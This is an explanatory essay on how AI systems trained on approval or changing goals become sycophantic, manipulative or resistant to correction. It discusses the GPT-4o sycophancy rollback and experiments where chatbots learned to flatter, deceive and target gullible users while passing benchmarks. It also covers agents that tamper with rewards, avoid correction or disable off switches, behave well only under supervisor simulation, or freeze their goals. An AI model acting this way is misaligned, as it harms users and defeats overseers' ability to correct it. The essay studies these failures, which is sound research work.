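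The tests before the release missed most of this. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers look good.

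Predictably, the comparison with real users failed to reveal the problem. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to check it. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up by flattering people would do well in both the training and the check.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. This fits the pattern of clickbait, where an immediate reward hides a later harm. But longer-term feedback would correct the problem only if flattered users eventually became dissatisfied. OpenAI also worries that people may come to rely on the chatbot emotionally, and those users might keep returning and giving it approval.

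The episode is good evidence that a deployed chatbot can become more flattering when its developer gives more weight to approval, but weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and did not report testing the ratings alone.

### Training a chatbot on users' approval

Experiments can isolate the effect of ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Other language models played its users and rated their conversations. The researchers trained the chatbot on especially good and bad ratings, repeating the cycle until satisfaction stopped rising. Conversations lasted only one or two steps.

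| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage it |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |
| Booking | Wants a ticket and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To say that the booking worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
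| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and enjoys it if they do | To omit the risks and so make trying it more likely |

Before this training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice cases. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same thing happened with Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

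At first, every user in the therapy setting rewarded encouragement. This was unrealistic, because many people would rather hear a difficult truth, so the researchers divided the users into two groups. "Gameable" users had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved of harmful encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the users' backgrounds gave no sign that they were gullible.

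This is personalisation working as intended, in that each user receives what that user will approve of. It also causes a problem for anyone testing the chatbot on typical users. Williams and colleagues ran standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity on their trained models and often found no effect. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

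They tried two remedies. The first was to mix in ordinary safety training data, which did little to reduce the harm even when it made up 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting, it improved the model's benchmark scores, which made the model look safer, but the harmful behaviour remained. The second was to have another language model veto harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings, which travellers would have discovered anyway, and learned a form of deception that is harder to notice, steering people away from booking at all.

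Williams and colleagues also examined whether the chatbot was manipulating people on purpose. They had a therapy chatbot, trained with 10% gameable users, write out its reasoning privately before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often included a willingness to deceive the user for that supposed benefit. They draw no firm conclusion about intent, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

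The main limitation is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the advice setting unrealistic. They reply that the argument needs only a small minority of users who reward harmful replies, and it is hard to believe that no such minority exists. They also cite a study of real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on ratings taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right.

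The experiments show that training on approval can produce serious harm even when the chatbot plans only one or two steps ahead, a limit that was supposed to protect people. They provide little evidence about longer horizons. When the researchers let the chatbot plan up to ten steps ahead, its behaviour was not noticeably worse, but training was too unstable for this to be reassuring.

### Is approval a reading of preferences?

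One could defend the one-step design by arguing that none of these chatbots uses it. The design measures preferences before the AI acts, whereas users give a thumbs-up after they have read the reply and it has already affected them.

The difference reverses the result for Bob. If the service asks him about the first video afterwards, he is already a conspiracy theorist and scores it at +100, so converting him raises the system's score even at a horizon of one step. The system again has an incentive to influence Bob, because it would score higher if it could set his preferences before he rated the video. Carroll and colleagues also compare standard training on human ratings to an objective that scores everything by the person's final preferences. They warn that standard training may teach a model to win its raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out information.

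A rating also measures something narrower than whether the person got what they wanted. The traveller who gives a thumbs-up for a booking that never happened still wants the ticket, but can rate only what the chatbot told them. Even an honest, well-timed report can reflect things other than preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing methods for learning preferences would infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, and that a dieter who breaks their diet prefers doughnuts. By the same reasoning, these methods will infer that people want to be flattered.

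Suppose the chatbots in the experiments had followed the one-step design properly, judging what actually happened by what each user wanted just before the reply. Lying would not help the booking assistant, because the traveller wants a real ticket. The advice chatbot would gain nothing from the user's later enjoyment, which comes after the user's preferences are read. But the other two might behave much as before, because the therapy user already wants encouragement before the chatbot replies, and the political user may already want agreement.

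For these users, how the AI responds depends on what the reading of their preferences records. If it records what they want at that moment, a one-step AI will encourage someone who wants to take drugs. If it records what they would want after calm thought, the AI may refuse, but someone has to work out what they would want, and taking the reading one step earlier does not help with that.

Commercial chatbots differ from the one-step design in other ways too. Between updates, a chatbot's training reflects what earlier users approved of, so the preferences it was trained to satisfy can be months old and may be mostly other people's. Memory of past conversations makes it more personal, and OpenAI says memory sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy, though it has no evidence that memory generally increases sycophancy. GPT-4o was also trained on several signals at once. OpenAI says the model's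 flattery increased when new signals weakened the primary one, which had limited flattery by a standard other than whether users liked the reply.

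## The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld: planning by the latest reading

The re-reading planner looks further ahead than the one-step design but still gains nothing by making Alice easier to please. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised 2021) examines such planners on a small grid where an agent can change its own reward function.

The agent moves one square at a time and pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At time $t$ the agent receives

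$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

where each $\Theta$ is either +1 or −1. By mistake, the task starts with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. The grid also has one special square for each number, and stepping on it flips that number's sign. The designers hope that the agent will pass the user, leave the special squares alone and gather diamonds.

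A standard reinforcement learner adds up the rewards it will receive, each calculated with the numbers that apply at the time. Its best policy is to set both numbers to +1 and push everything into the goal area. A one-step lag would only delay the gain, as with Bob's conversion.

### Scoring the future by the present goal

The remedy is *current-reward-function optimisation*, the formal counterpart of the re-reading planner. At time $k$ the agent maximises

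$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

where $m$ is the last step of the task. Flipping the sign for diamonds no longer helps, because today's function still gives every diamond in the goal area −1.

In the original version of this idea, from Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), the agent rewrites its code only after proving that doing so has higher expected utility than continuing unchanged. It may even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Such a machine would not adopt a goal just because it was easier. For the same reason, a machine that valued rocks would reject the user's correction, since a future spent on diamonds scores badly under a utility function that rewards rocks.

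### Foreseeing or ignoring a change of goal

An agent that keeps re-reading its goal may undo its own work. On the grid, it might push rocks into the goal area and then, after the correction, push them out to make room for diamonds. This is *time inconsistency*, in which an agent makes a plan that it will later abandon because its goal has changed.

Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) shows that plans can also shift when the value of each outcome stays fixed. Their agent looks only two steps ahead and can either collect a payoff or wait. The payoff grows with waiting, so at every step the best plan is to wait now and collect at the next step, and the agent never collects anything. A re-reading planner that always looks the same number of steps ahead has the same weakness, even if the person's preferences never change. The rocks-and-diamonds agent has a fixed end date,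 which removes this weakness, so its plans change only when its reward function does.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two ways for such an agent to plan. A *foreseeing* agent predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function is then in force. It works backwards from the last step, calculating what it would do there under each possible reward function, then uses the results to plan the step before, and so on. An agent that values rocks predicts that it would gather diamonds after meeting the user, which scores badly under its current reward function. So it walks around the user, avoids the special squares and gathers rocks to the end. It reads its reward function at every step, but the function contains the same mistake every time. If it could edit its own program, it might also make its current goal permanent.

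An *ignoring* agent plans as if its present goal would govern all its later actions. It expects to keep pushing rocks after meeting the user, so the meeting doesn't reduce the reward it expects. It therefore takes the direct route, where the user stands. Its next reading rewards diamonds, and it gathers diamonds from then on.

| Agent | What scores a future state | How it predicts its later actions | What it does |
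|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The reward function in force at that time | They will maximise its total reward | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything |
| Foreseeing | Today's reward function | They will serve later reward functions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Ignoring | Today's reward function | They will serve today's reward function | Passes the user and gathers diamonds |

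The formula for the re-reading planner describes the ignoring agent, since it chooses the next action together with a policy for every later step.

The ignoring agent behaves well partly because of the layout. It is indifferent to correction and doesn't seek it. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks. If a special square lay on its direct route, it would step on the square and flip the sign.

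Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) had preferred the foreseeing agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, because they proved that it changes itself only in ways that do no harm by its original goal, whereas an ignoring agent may damage itself by accident. They measured performance by the agent's initial utility function, which they assumed to be right, so any real change of goal counted as damage. But they warned that the foreseeing agent would resist its designers if that function was wrong. On the grid, the initial function is wrong, so the user's change is a repair. The later paper leaves the choice between the two agents open, since it depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

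A person's preferences are harder to classify, because a reading that is right today may be out of date tomorrow without anyone having made a mistake. The ignoring agent will follow that change, as the rule intends, but it will also follow a change that it caused by accident.

### The assumptions behind the result

To generalize these results, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* examines when influencing the reward function is an *instrumental goal*, meaning a way for the agent to get more reward. The paper represents each agent's situation as a diagram whose arrows stand for causes. An agent can have this instrumental goal only if a chain of arrows runs from an action, through the reward function, to a later reward, and even then it may not.

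Claim 1 is that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function, because its actions can change the function that determines its reward.

Claim 2 concerns the foreseeing agent. This agent's action can affect its later reward function, which affects its later actions, which in turn affect the state of the world and so the score under today's reward function. Under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal this agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it.

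| Assumption | Meaning | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions | The agent may change it to convince others that it will cooperate |
| Uninformative | The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop | A foreseeing agent may change it to learn something from the user's reaction |
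| State-based | The reward function scores states of the world and not later reward functions | The agent may protect or change it because today's function gives it points for doing so |

Claim 3 is that the ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, provided the function is private and state-based. The claim doesn't need the assumption about information, because the agent doesn't plan to learn anything from later reward functions. This is the strongest result in favour of the re-reading planner, and it doesn't depend on how capable the agent is.

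### Learning algorithms that ignore interference

The agents above work from an explicit model of the grid. Many reinforcement learners have no such model and learn from trial and error, and some of them may be foreseeing or ignoring by nature. Q-learning and a related method, SARSA, both estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

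$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In SARSA, $a'$ is the action that actually comes next. Suppose a supervisor often takes over in $s'$ and makes the agent stand still. SARSA's target then includes the lower value of standing still, so the agent learns to avoid $s'$. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best action in $s'$, whatever the supervisor does.

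*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares the methods on two small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while SARSA did the opposite. No method behaved well on both grids, because a learner that ignores the supervisor's interference also ignores the whisky's effect on its moves.

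A version of SARSA that takes $a'$ from the agent's own policy, rather than from what the supervisor lets it do, behaved like Q-learning, even though it learns the value of the policy it is following and Q-learning learns the value of another policy. This distinction therefore does not explain why standard SARSA and Q-learning behave differently, as researchers had suspected it did.

In a third experiment, a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it do the real task. If the agent exploited a flaw in the reward during the simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw every time, and the supervisor stopped it. An evolutionary method, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward, learned to avoid exploiting the flaw in the simulation and then exploit it in the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is preferable despite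 its lower reward, because it makes the flaw obvious.

These results support the link between Q-learning and the ignoring agent only by analogy, because the supervisor changed the agents' actions, not their goals. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* rightly suggests only that some versions of SARSA may be naturally foreseeing and Q-learning naturally ignoring.

A designer can also build acceptance of updates into the goal itself. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives the agent a free option to refuse any update to its goal. The agent estimates how well each action would turn out, by its current goal, if it used that option. It then receives this estimate as its reward, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts updates:

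$$R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{accept}]$$

The agent wastes effort if it goes out of its way to block an update, because the estimate is already calculated as if refusing carried no penalty. Accepting the update then earns the agent the bonus.

Hudson distinguishes this problem from the question Carroll and colleagues study, which moment's preferences should count. But the proof that the method loses no performance relies on a condition much like privacy, that an action must have the same effects on the world whatever goal the agent has.

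### When the reward function is a living person's preferences

In the gridworld, the reward function is a pair of numbers that only the agent responds to, but people act on their own preferences. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* shows this in its diagram of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a system infers what a person wants from what they do. In the diagram, the person's preferences influence their actions, which help determine the next state of the world. The DR-MDP also allows preferences to affect the world, since its transition function lets the next state depend on $\theta_t$.

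So the privacy assumption fails for a living person, and Claim 3 no longer protects them. The rest of this argument is an inference from that failure and uses invented numbers.

Maya asks her assistant to turn her yard into a vegetable garden. By today's reading of her preferences, she values a finished garden at 10 and an unfinished one at 0. The garden will succeed only if she waters it all summer. If the assistant doesn't influence her, there is a 40% chance she will come to want a parking space instead and stop watering. The assistant can prevent this by hiding messages from neighbours who praise their own parking spaces. By today's reading, she would lose 1 point from missing her neighbours' news.

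| Plan | Score by today's reading |
|---|---|
| Plant the garden and leave her preferences alone | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Plant the garden and hide the messages | 10 − 1 = **9** |

The re-reading planner hides the messages. It does this without predicting any change in its own goal, as an ignoring agent should. It only has to predict that someone who wants a parking space won't water beans. More generally, let $p$ be the chance that she stops cooperating if the assistant leaves her alone, $q$ the chance if it influences her, $V$ the value of her cooperation by today's reading and $c$ the cost of the influence. Influence pays when

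$$(p - q)V > c$$

If her cooperation makes no difference, $V$ is zero and the incentive disappears. This is the case that the privacy assumption describes.

Claim 2 also assumes privacy, so it doesn't guarantee that the planner would at worst keep Maya as she is. Suppose the assistant could make her a fanatical gardener who gives up all her evenings to produce a garden worth 14 by today's reading. If persuading her subtracts 1 from the score, this plan scores 13, which is better than hiding the messages. If today's Maya values her evenings at 6, the plan scores only 7 and the assistant won't choose it. Her present preferences therefore protect her from effects she would mind now, but not from becoming a different person if the reading records nothing about that. Once she has become a fanatic, the next reading will reflect her new preferences and the assistant will serve those.

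A better reading might record that Maya doesn't want to become a fanatic. It would then no longer be state-based, though, because it would score her later preferences as well as her yard. This would give the assistant more reasons to influence her, including some she would welcome. A smoker who wants to stop craving cigarettes, for example, wants this kind of influence. But the same reasons would also apply to someone who is merely afraid of changing their mind.

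The incentive is weak when the assistant can finish before Maya has time to interfere, and it grows as the project gets longer and more of the work is left to her. The one-step design largely avoids this incentive because her altered preferences affect the yard only after the single step it scores, but that design would also never plant a garden.

A designer could try to restore privacy by making the planner ignore changes in Maya as well as changes in its own goal. It would predict her behaviour as if she kept today's preferences. It would then expect a score of 10 if it left her alone and 9 if it hid the messages, so it would leave her alone. The true expected score of leaving her alone would still be 6, so the planner would lose 3 points by today's reading. It would also be overconfident about long projects, since it would never prepare for her losing interest. These drawbacks seem acceptable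 for a vegetable garden, but they would be more serious in a system that helps people decide whether to take on a mortgage.

### Learning a goal without steering it

Another approach lets a system plan for future changes to its goal without giving it a reason to steer them. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the idea with an envelope. An agent that must maximise the reward someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal, but an agent that must maximise whatever reward is written there an hour from now can write the goal itself.

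Under the rule, the system reads people's preferences before each action, so an action can't change the reading it is based on, but it may change later ones. The summed design counts scores from all the later readings, so it has a direct reason to influence them. The planner counts only the current reading, though it may influence later ones as a way of getting people's help.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a process for learning a reward function can have. It is *unriggable* if the expected result is the same whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows:

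$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{learned}} \mid h, \pi] \text{ does not depend on } \pi, \text{ for every history } h$$

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. The paper's example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of the parent the child asks. Becoming a banker yields a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor yields 1.

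| What the parents will say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either career equally likely | None, because both parents reveal the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each career with equal chance, independently | None on average, but the answer may differ | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | The child chooses the career by choosing the parent | Riggable |

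Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if it wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it gets the reward if it loses instead. The reward still has a 50% chance of depending on a white win and a 50% chance of depending on a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the change, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

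Riggable processes can also make an agent avoid learning. In a grid version of the career example, each move reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that has asked neither parent gives both careers equal weight. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent never asked and went straight for the banker's money. It scored this at 4.9, but the correct score was −0.1. An agent that acted on the predicted answer earned 0.9.

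That second agent used a *counterfactual* method, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent works out which reward function the process would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, then maximises that function. In the career grid, the default is to walk to the mother. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the default could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the reward function, so it gathers diamonds.

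*Direct Bayesian learning* instead assumes that there is one intended reward function, $\Theta_*$, and treats everything the user says or does as evidence about it:

$$P(\Theta_* \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \Theta_*)\, P(\Theta_*)$$

On the grid, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible, even if this requires a detour.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* shows that, under versions of the same three assumptions, an agent using either method has only one kind of reason to influence what it learns from, which is to make that source more informative. This is often desirable, but it could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force. Both methods also let the agent prepare for a correction. An agent that expects one may avoid actions that are hard to undo, whereas the re-reading planner pushes rocks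 into the goal area until the correction arrives.

But both need much more from their designers than re-reading does. A direct learner never observes $\Theta_*$, so the designers have to specify how people's words and actions relate to it. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual method avoids this problem but requires a safe default policy and a good model of what would have happened under it. Both can require a lot of computation. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers must settle a great deal in advance. Re-reading requires far less foresight, because the next reading can correct the last one.

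The direct learner also works badly for people whose preferences really change. Suppose Maya's reports match her wishes 80% of the time. The assistant starts with even odds between a garden and a parking space, then receives ten reports favouring the garden, which bring the odds to $4^{10}$ to 1. Then she changes her mind, and every new report favours the parking space. Each one divides the odds by four, so it takes ten to make them even and an eleventh to change the plan. The re-reading planner changes its plan after the first. The direct learner is slow because it assumes that her wishes never change. Its designers could let $\Theta_*$ change over time, but if the assistant's actions can affect that change, the process may become riggable again.

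The counterfactual method has trouble with preference changes that the assistant helps cause for good reasons. Suppose the assistant gives Maya an honest soil test showing lead in her yard, and she gives up the garden. If the default policy is to do nothing, she would never have seen the test and would still want vegetables, so the assistant would keep planting them. A default that included giving her honest information would solve this case, but the designers would have to decide beforehand what counts as honest.

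Neither method removes the assistant's reason to manipulate Maya into helping. Both rely on privacy, but she acts on her preferences however the assistant learns about them. A counterfactual assistant might correctly conclude that she would have wanted the garden if it had done nothing. It would still satisfy that preference better if the actual Maya kept watering, so it could have a reason to hide her neighbours' messages.

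*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* proposes combining the approaches. The agent learns its goal by an uninfluenceable process but ignores the possibility that the user may later change that process, so it has no reason to prevent the change. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function, which turns the agent into a re-reading planner. This would let Maya take over from a learner that kept dismissing her change of mind, if she still wanted to and knew there was something to correct.

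## An AI serving only people now alive: frozen preferences and proposed repairs

The assistants in the earlier examples each served one person. An AI that serves a whole population can also satisfy more preferences by changing who is in the population. Preference utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (Wei Dai, 2010) begins with a question asked on a web forum for utilitarians in 2007: if the aim is to make preferences and the world match, wouldn't it be easier to change the preferences?

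Dai imagines a superintelligent AI that scores each possible history of the world, $w$, by adding up how good it is according to everyone who ever lives in it:

$$U(w) = \sum_{i \text{ lives in } w} u_i(w)$$

The AI's own choices help determine who lives in $w$, so it might kill everyone now alive and create people who are easier to satisfy, or persuade existing people to be happier with the world as it is. The commenter Hal Finney wasn't so alarmed by the persuasion, because there are probably strong limits to what people can be talked into. Dai replied that an AI that ran into those limits would alter people physically instead.

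Dai then restricts the sum to people who exist at the time $t$ when the AI makes its decision:

$$U'_t(w) = \sum_{i \text{ alive at } t} u_i(w)$$

Creating contented people no longer raises the AI's score, and killing people now alive lowers it if they would rather live. This design applies the re-reading planner to a population.

But the AI's goal now changes whenever somebody is born or dies. An AI that foresees this and can rewrite its own code will expect to serve its present goal better by replacing "people alive when I decide" with "people alive at $T_0$", where $T_0$ is the date of the rewriting. After that its goal never changes, and people born later count only as far as those alive at $T_0$ cared about them. Dai doubts that a utilitarian would want the people alive at one arbitrary moment to shape the whole future. The post reappears in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's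 2025 list of AI risk problems that need to be clearer to others.

A commenter called LauraABJ thought that changes in a single person's preferences were a far worse problem. Someone addicted to heroin really does prefer it to a normal life. An AI that follows such changes might lead everyone into some equivalent of addiction, but one that keeps to the preferences people have today leaves no room for growth.

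Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai by proposing what amounts to the re-reading planner. The AI would decide whether to industrialise a tribe by the tribe's present wishes. If it went ahead, it would make its next decisions by the wishes of the industrialised tribe. Justin Shovelain asked what would keep this AI from immediately rewriting itself to serve only people's current wishes, since doing so would score very well by those wishes. Armstrong conceded that the idea didn't work in that simple form.

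### Which goal is the current one?

Mitchell Porter, who also replied in the comments on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, thought that only a badly programmed AI would freeze its goal. A goal that counts different people at different times is a different function from one that always counts the people of $T_0$. The two score the same future differently, so an AI maximising one has no reason to switch to the other. Porter argued that the phrase "current utility function" is ambiguous when a goal depends on time.

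An invented example shows why the meaning matters. A village's AI decides how to use a plot of land for two generations. Today's residents value an orchard at 10 and a football pitch at 2 in each generation. By default, their children will value the orchard at 2 and the pitch at 10. If the AI brings the children up to love orchards, they will value the orchard at 15 instead. The parents don't mind whether the AI does this.

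| Plan | Today's residents score both generations | Each generation scores its own time |
|---|---|---|
| Plant an orchard, then read the children's wishes and build a pitch | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Plant an orchard and freeze the goal | **10 + 10 = 20** | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Plant an orchard and bring up children who love orchards | **10 + 10 = 20** | **10 + 15 = 25** |

Porter is right about the summed design, in which the AI uses the last column. That AI would lose 8 points by freezing preferences, but it has a strong reason to influence the children. Dai's AI, which lets today's residents score both generations, gains 8 points by freezing preferences. The phrase is ambiguous, as Porter said, but both ways of making it precise cause problems.

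Dai's argument also depends on the AI foreseeing its own change of goal. An AI that ignored this change would expect to keep the orchard anyway, so it would see no reason to freeze its goal. The one-step design has no reason to do so either, because its scoring stops before the next reading takes effect.

In the middle column, bringing up children who love orchards scores as well as freezing the goal, because when the AI reads the children's wishes, they will match the goal it already had. Repairing Dai's AI by preventing it from blocking new readings may therefore achieve little if it can still influence the wishes it reads.

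### The case for freezing

Some of Dai's readers thought the frozen goal was the right result. The commenter wedrifid pointed out that many people alive now care about future people, so an AI that served only the living would look after future people too. Another commenter, jimmy, wanted the AI to serve jimmy's own preferences, which already gave other people some weight, and saw giving them any more as a matter of useful cooperation.

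Suppose today's villagers add 9 points to any use of the land that gives their children what the children want. By the villagers' wishes, the pitch is then worth 11 in the children's time and the orchard 10, so an AI with a frozen goal builds the pitch. It still has to find out what the children want, but it treats this as a fact about the world and not as a new goal. If the villagers add only 7 points, the orchard stays. How well an AI with a frozen goal treats later generations therefore depends on how strongly people at $T_0$ happened to care about them, and on whether those people cared about their children's own wishes or only about their own idea of a good life for their children.

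Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more general defence of freezing in a comment on another post, Armstrong's *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (2017). When an agent that follows a reward function $R$ designs another agent, the design that scores best on $R$ is usually one that also follows $R$. Freezing the reward therefore seemed to Kosoy "the correct answer by definition".

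The post was about one person with two kinds of reward, a long-term one, $R^l$, and a short-term one, $R^s$, which fades faster with distance:

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \big(\gamma_l^{\tau} R^l_{t+\tau} + \gamma_s^{\tau} R^s_{t+\tau}\big), \qquad 0 < \gamma_s < \gamma_l \le 1$$

Suppose $\gamma_l$ is 1, $\gamma_s$ is ½, and dessert is the short-term reward. Tonight the person gives full weight to tonight's dessert and 1/1,024 of that weight to a dessert ten days away, but on the tenth day they will give that day's dessert full weight. An assistant that freezes tonight's weights will soon stop bringing dessert. Armstrong objects that this almost entirely removes one of the person's sources of reward, though the person may regard a taste for dessert as a quirk worth keeping.

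Kosoy's reasoning is sound for an agent that already has a goal and must choose a successor. But designers can't use it to decide which day's goal to start from, because tomorrow the same reasoning would justify freezing tomorrow's weights. Dai's AI needn't contain a programming error, since a capable planner will tend to protect whatever goal it has. Designers who want later readings to count must therefore give it different incentives.

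One could also avoid choosing a date. Dai mentions the economist Robin Hanson, whose approach counts everyone's preferences, including those of the dead, future people and people who could exist but never will. A commenter called RobinZ noted that if all these preferences had equal weight, they would cancel out, since every possible set of preferences has an exact opposite. Hanson replied that existing creatures' wishes about who else should exist would break the tie. In the version Hanson calls "dealism", people get weight from what they can offer in a deal and from the concern of others who have something to offer. People not yet born have nothing to offer, so they would depend on the concern of the living, much as they do under a frozen goal.

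### Judging a plan by today's goal or tomorrow's

Shovelain later returned to the problem with Joar Skalse. Their paper *Updating Utility Functions* considers an AI whose goal is $U_1$ and a plan that leads to an outcome $O$, in which its goal would be $U_2$. The AI pursues its goal *de re* if it scores the plan as $U_1(O)$, and *de dicto* if it scores the plan as $U_2(O)$. The terms come from philosophy, where they separate a wish about a particular thing from a wish about whatever fits a description. "Do what the village wants" could mean keeping the orchard, because the village wants that now (*de re*), or doing whatever the village wants when the time comes (*de dicto*).

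An AI that pursues its goal de re will resist any change to that goal, while one that pursues its goal de dicto will have an incentive to *wirehead*, which here means giving itself a goal that is trivial to satisfy. The re-reading planner scores every plan de re. The summed design scores its next step by a reading it can no longer change, but scores all later steps de dicto.

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) shows both faults with a scenario borrowed from a comedy sketch. An agent thinks baking people cakes and killing them are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The table extends Armstrong's calculation to the expected score for asking.

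| How the agent scores the result of asking | Either answer is equally likely | It is sure to hear "cake" | It is sure to hear "death" |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present, undecided values | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have after the answer | 2 | 1 | 3 |

An agent that uses its present values never gains by asking, since asking never scores above 1.5. An agent that uses its later values asks if the answer is uncertain, avoids asking if it expects to hear "cake", and is eager to ask if it expects to hear "death", which is easier to carry out. If it had better ways to manipulate the answer, it would try to get the easier one.

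Armstrong derives a condition that would rule this out, called *conservation of expected ethics*. Write $C(u)$ for the claim that $u$ is the correct set of values. Then for every action $a$ and every fact $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

The agent can expect to learn which values are correct, but it can't expect any action to push its beliefs in a chosen direction. This condition is stricter than the previous section's unriggable learning because it must hold given any fact, including which option is easier. Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the condition, and turned to a cruder method.

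### Compensating the agent for its old goal

The method goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which describes someone holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the safeguard operates, without giving it any false beliefs.

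Armstrong's 2015 paper applies the idea to changes of goal. An agent with goal $u$ receives a signal to adopt goal $v$. The signal almost always gets through ($u \to v$), but there is a tiny chance that something blocks it for good ($u \to u$). If the signal gets through, the agent's new goal is

$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid u \to v) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid u \to u)$$

plus constants from earlier changes. The agent pays back whatever it expects to gain from having $v$ and receives whatever it expected from keeping $u$.

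In the village, the AI could expect 10 points from the children's time if it kept its old goal and the orchard. If it switches to the wishes of children who want a pitch, it expects 10 − 10 + 10 = 10. If it first makes them love orchards, it expects 15 − 15 + 10 = 10. Armstrong proves that an agent of this kind pursues $u$ before the change and $v$ after it, and gains nothing by preventing the change or speeding it up. At every step it chooses the action that would be best if its present goal never changed.

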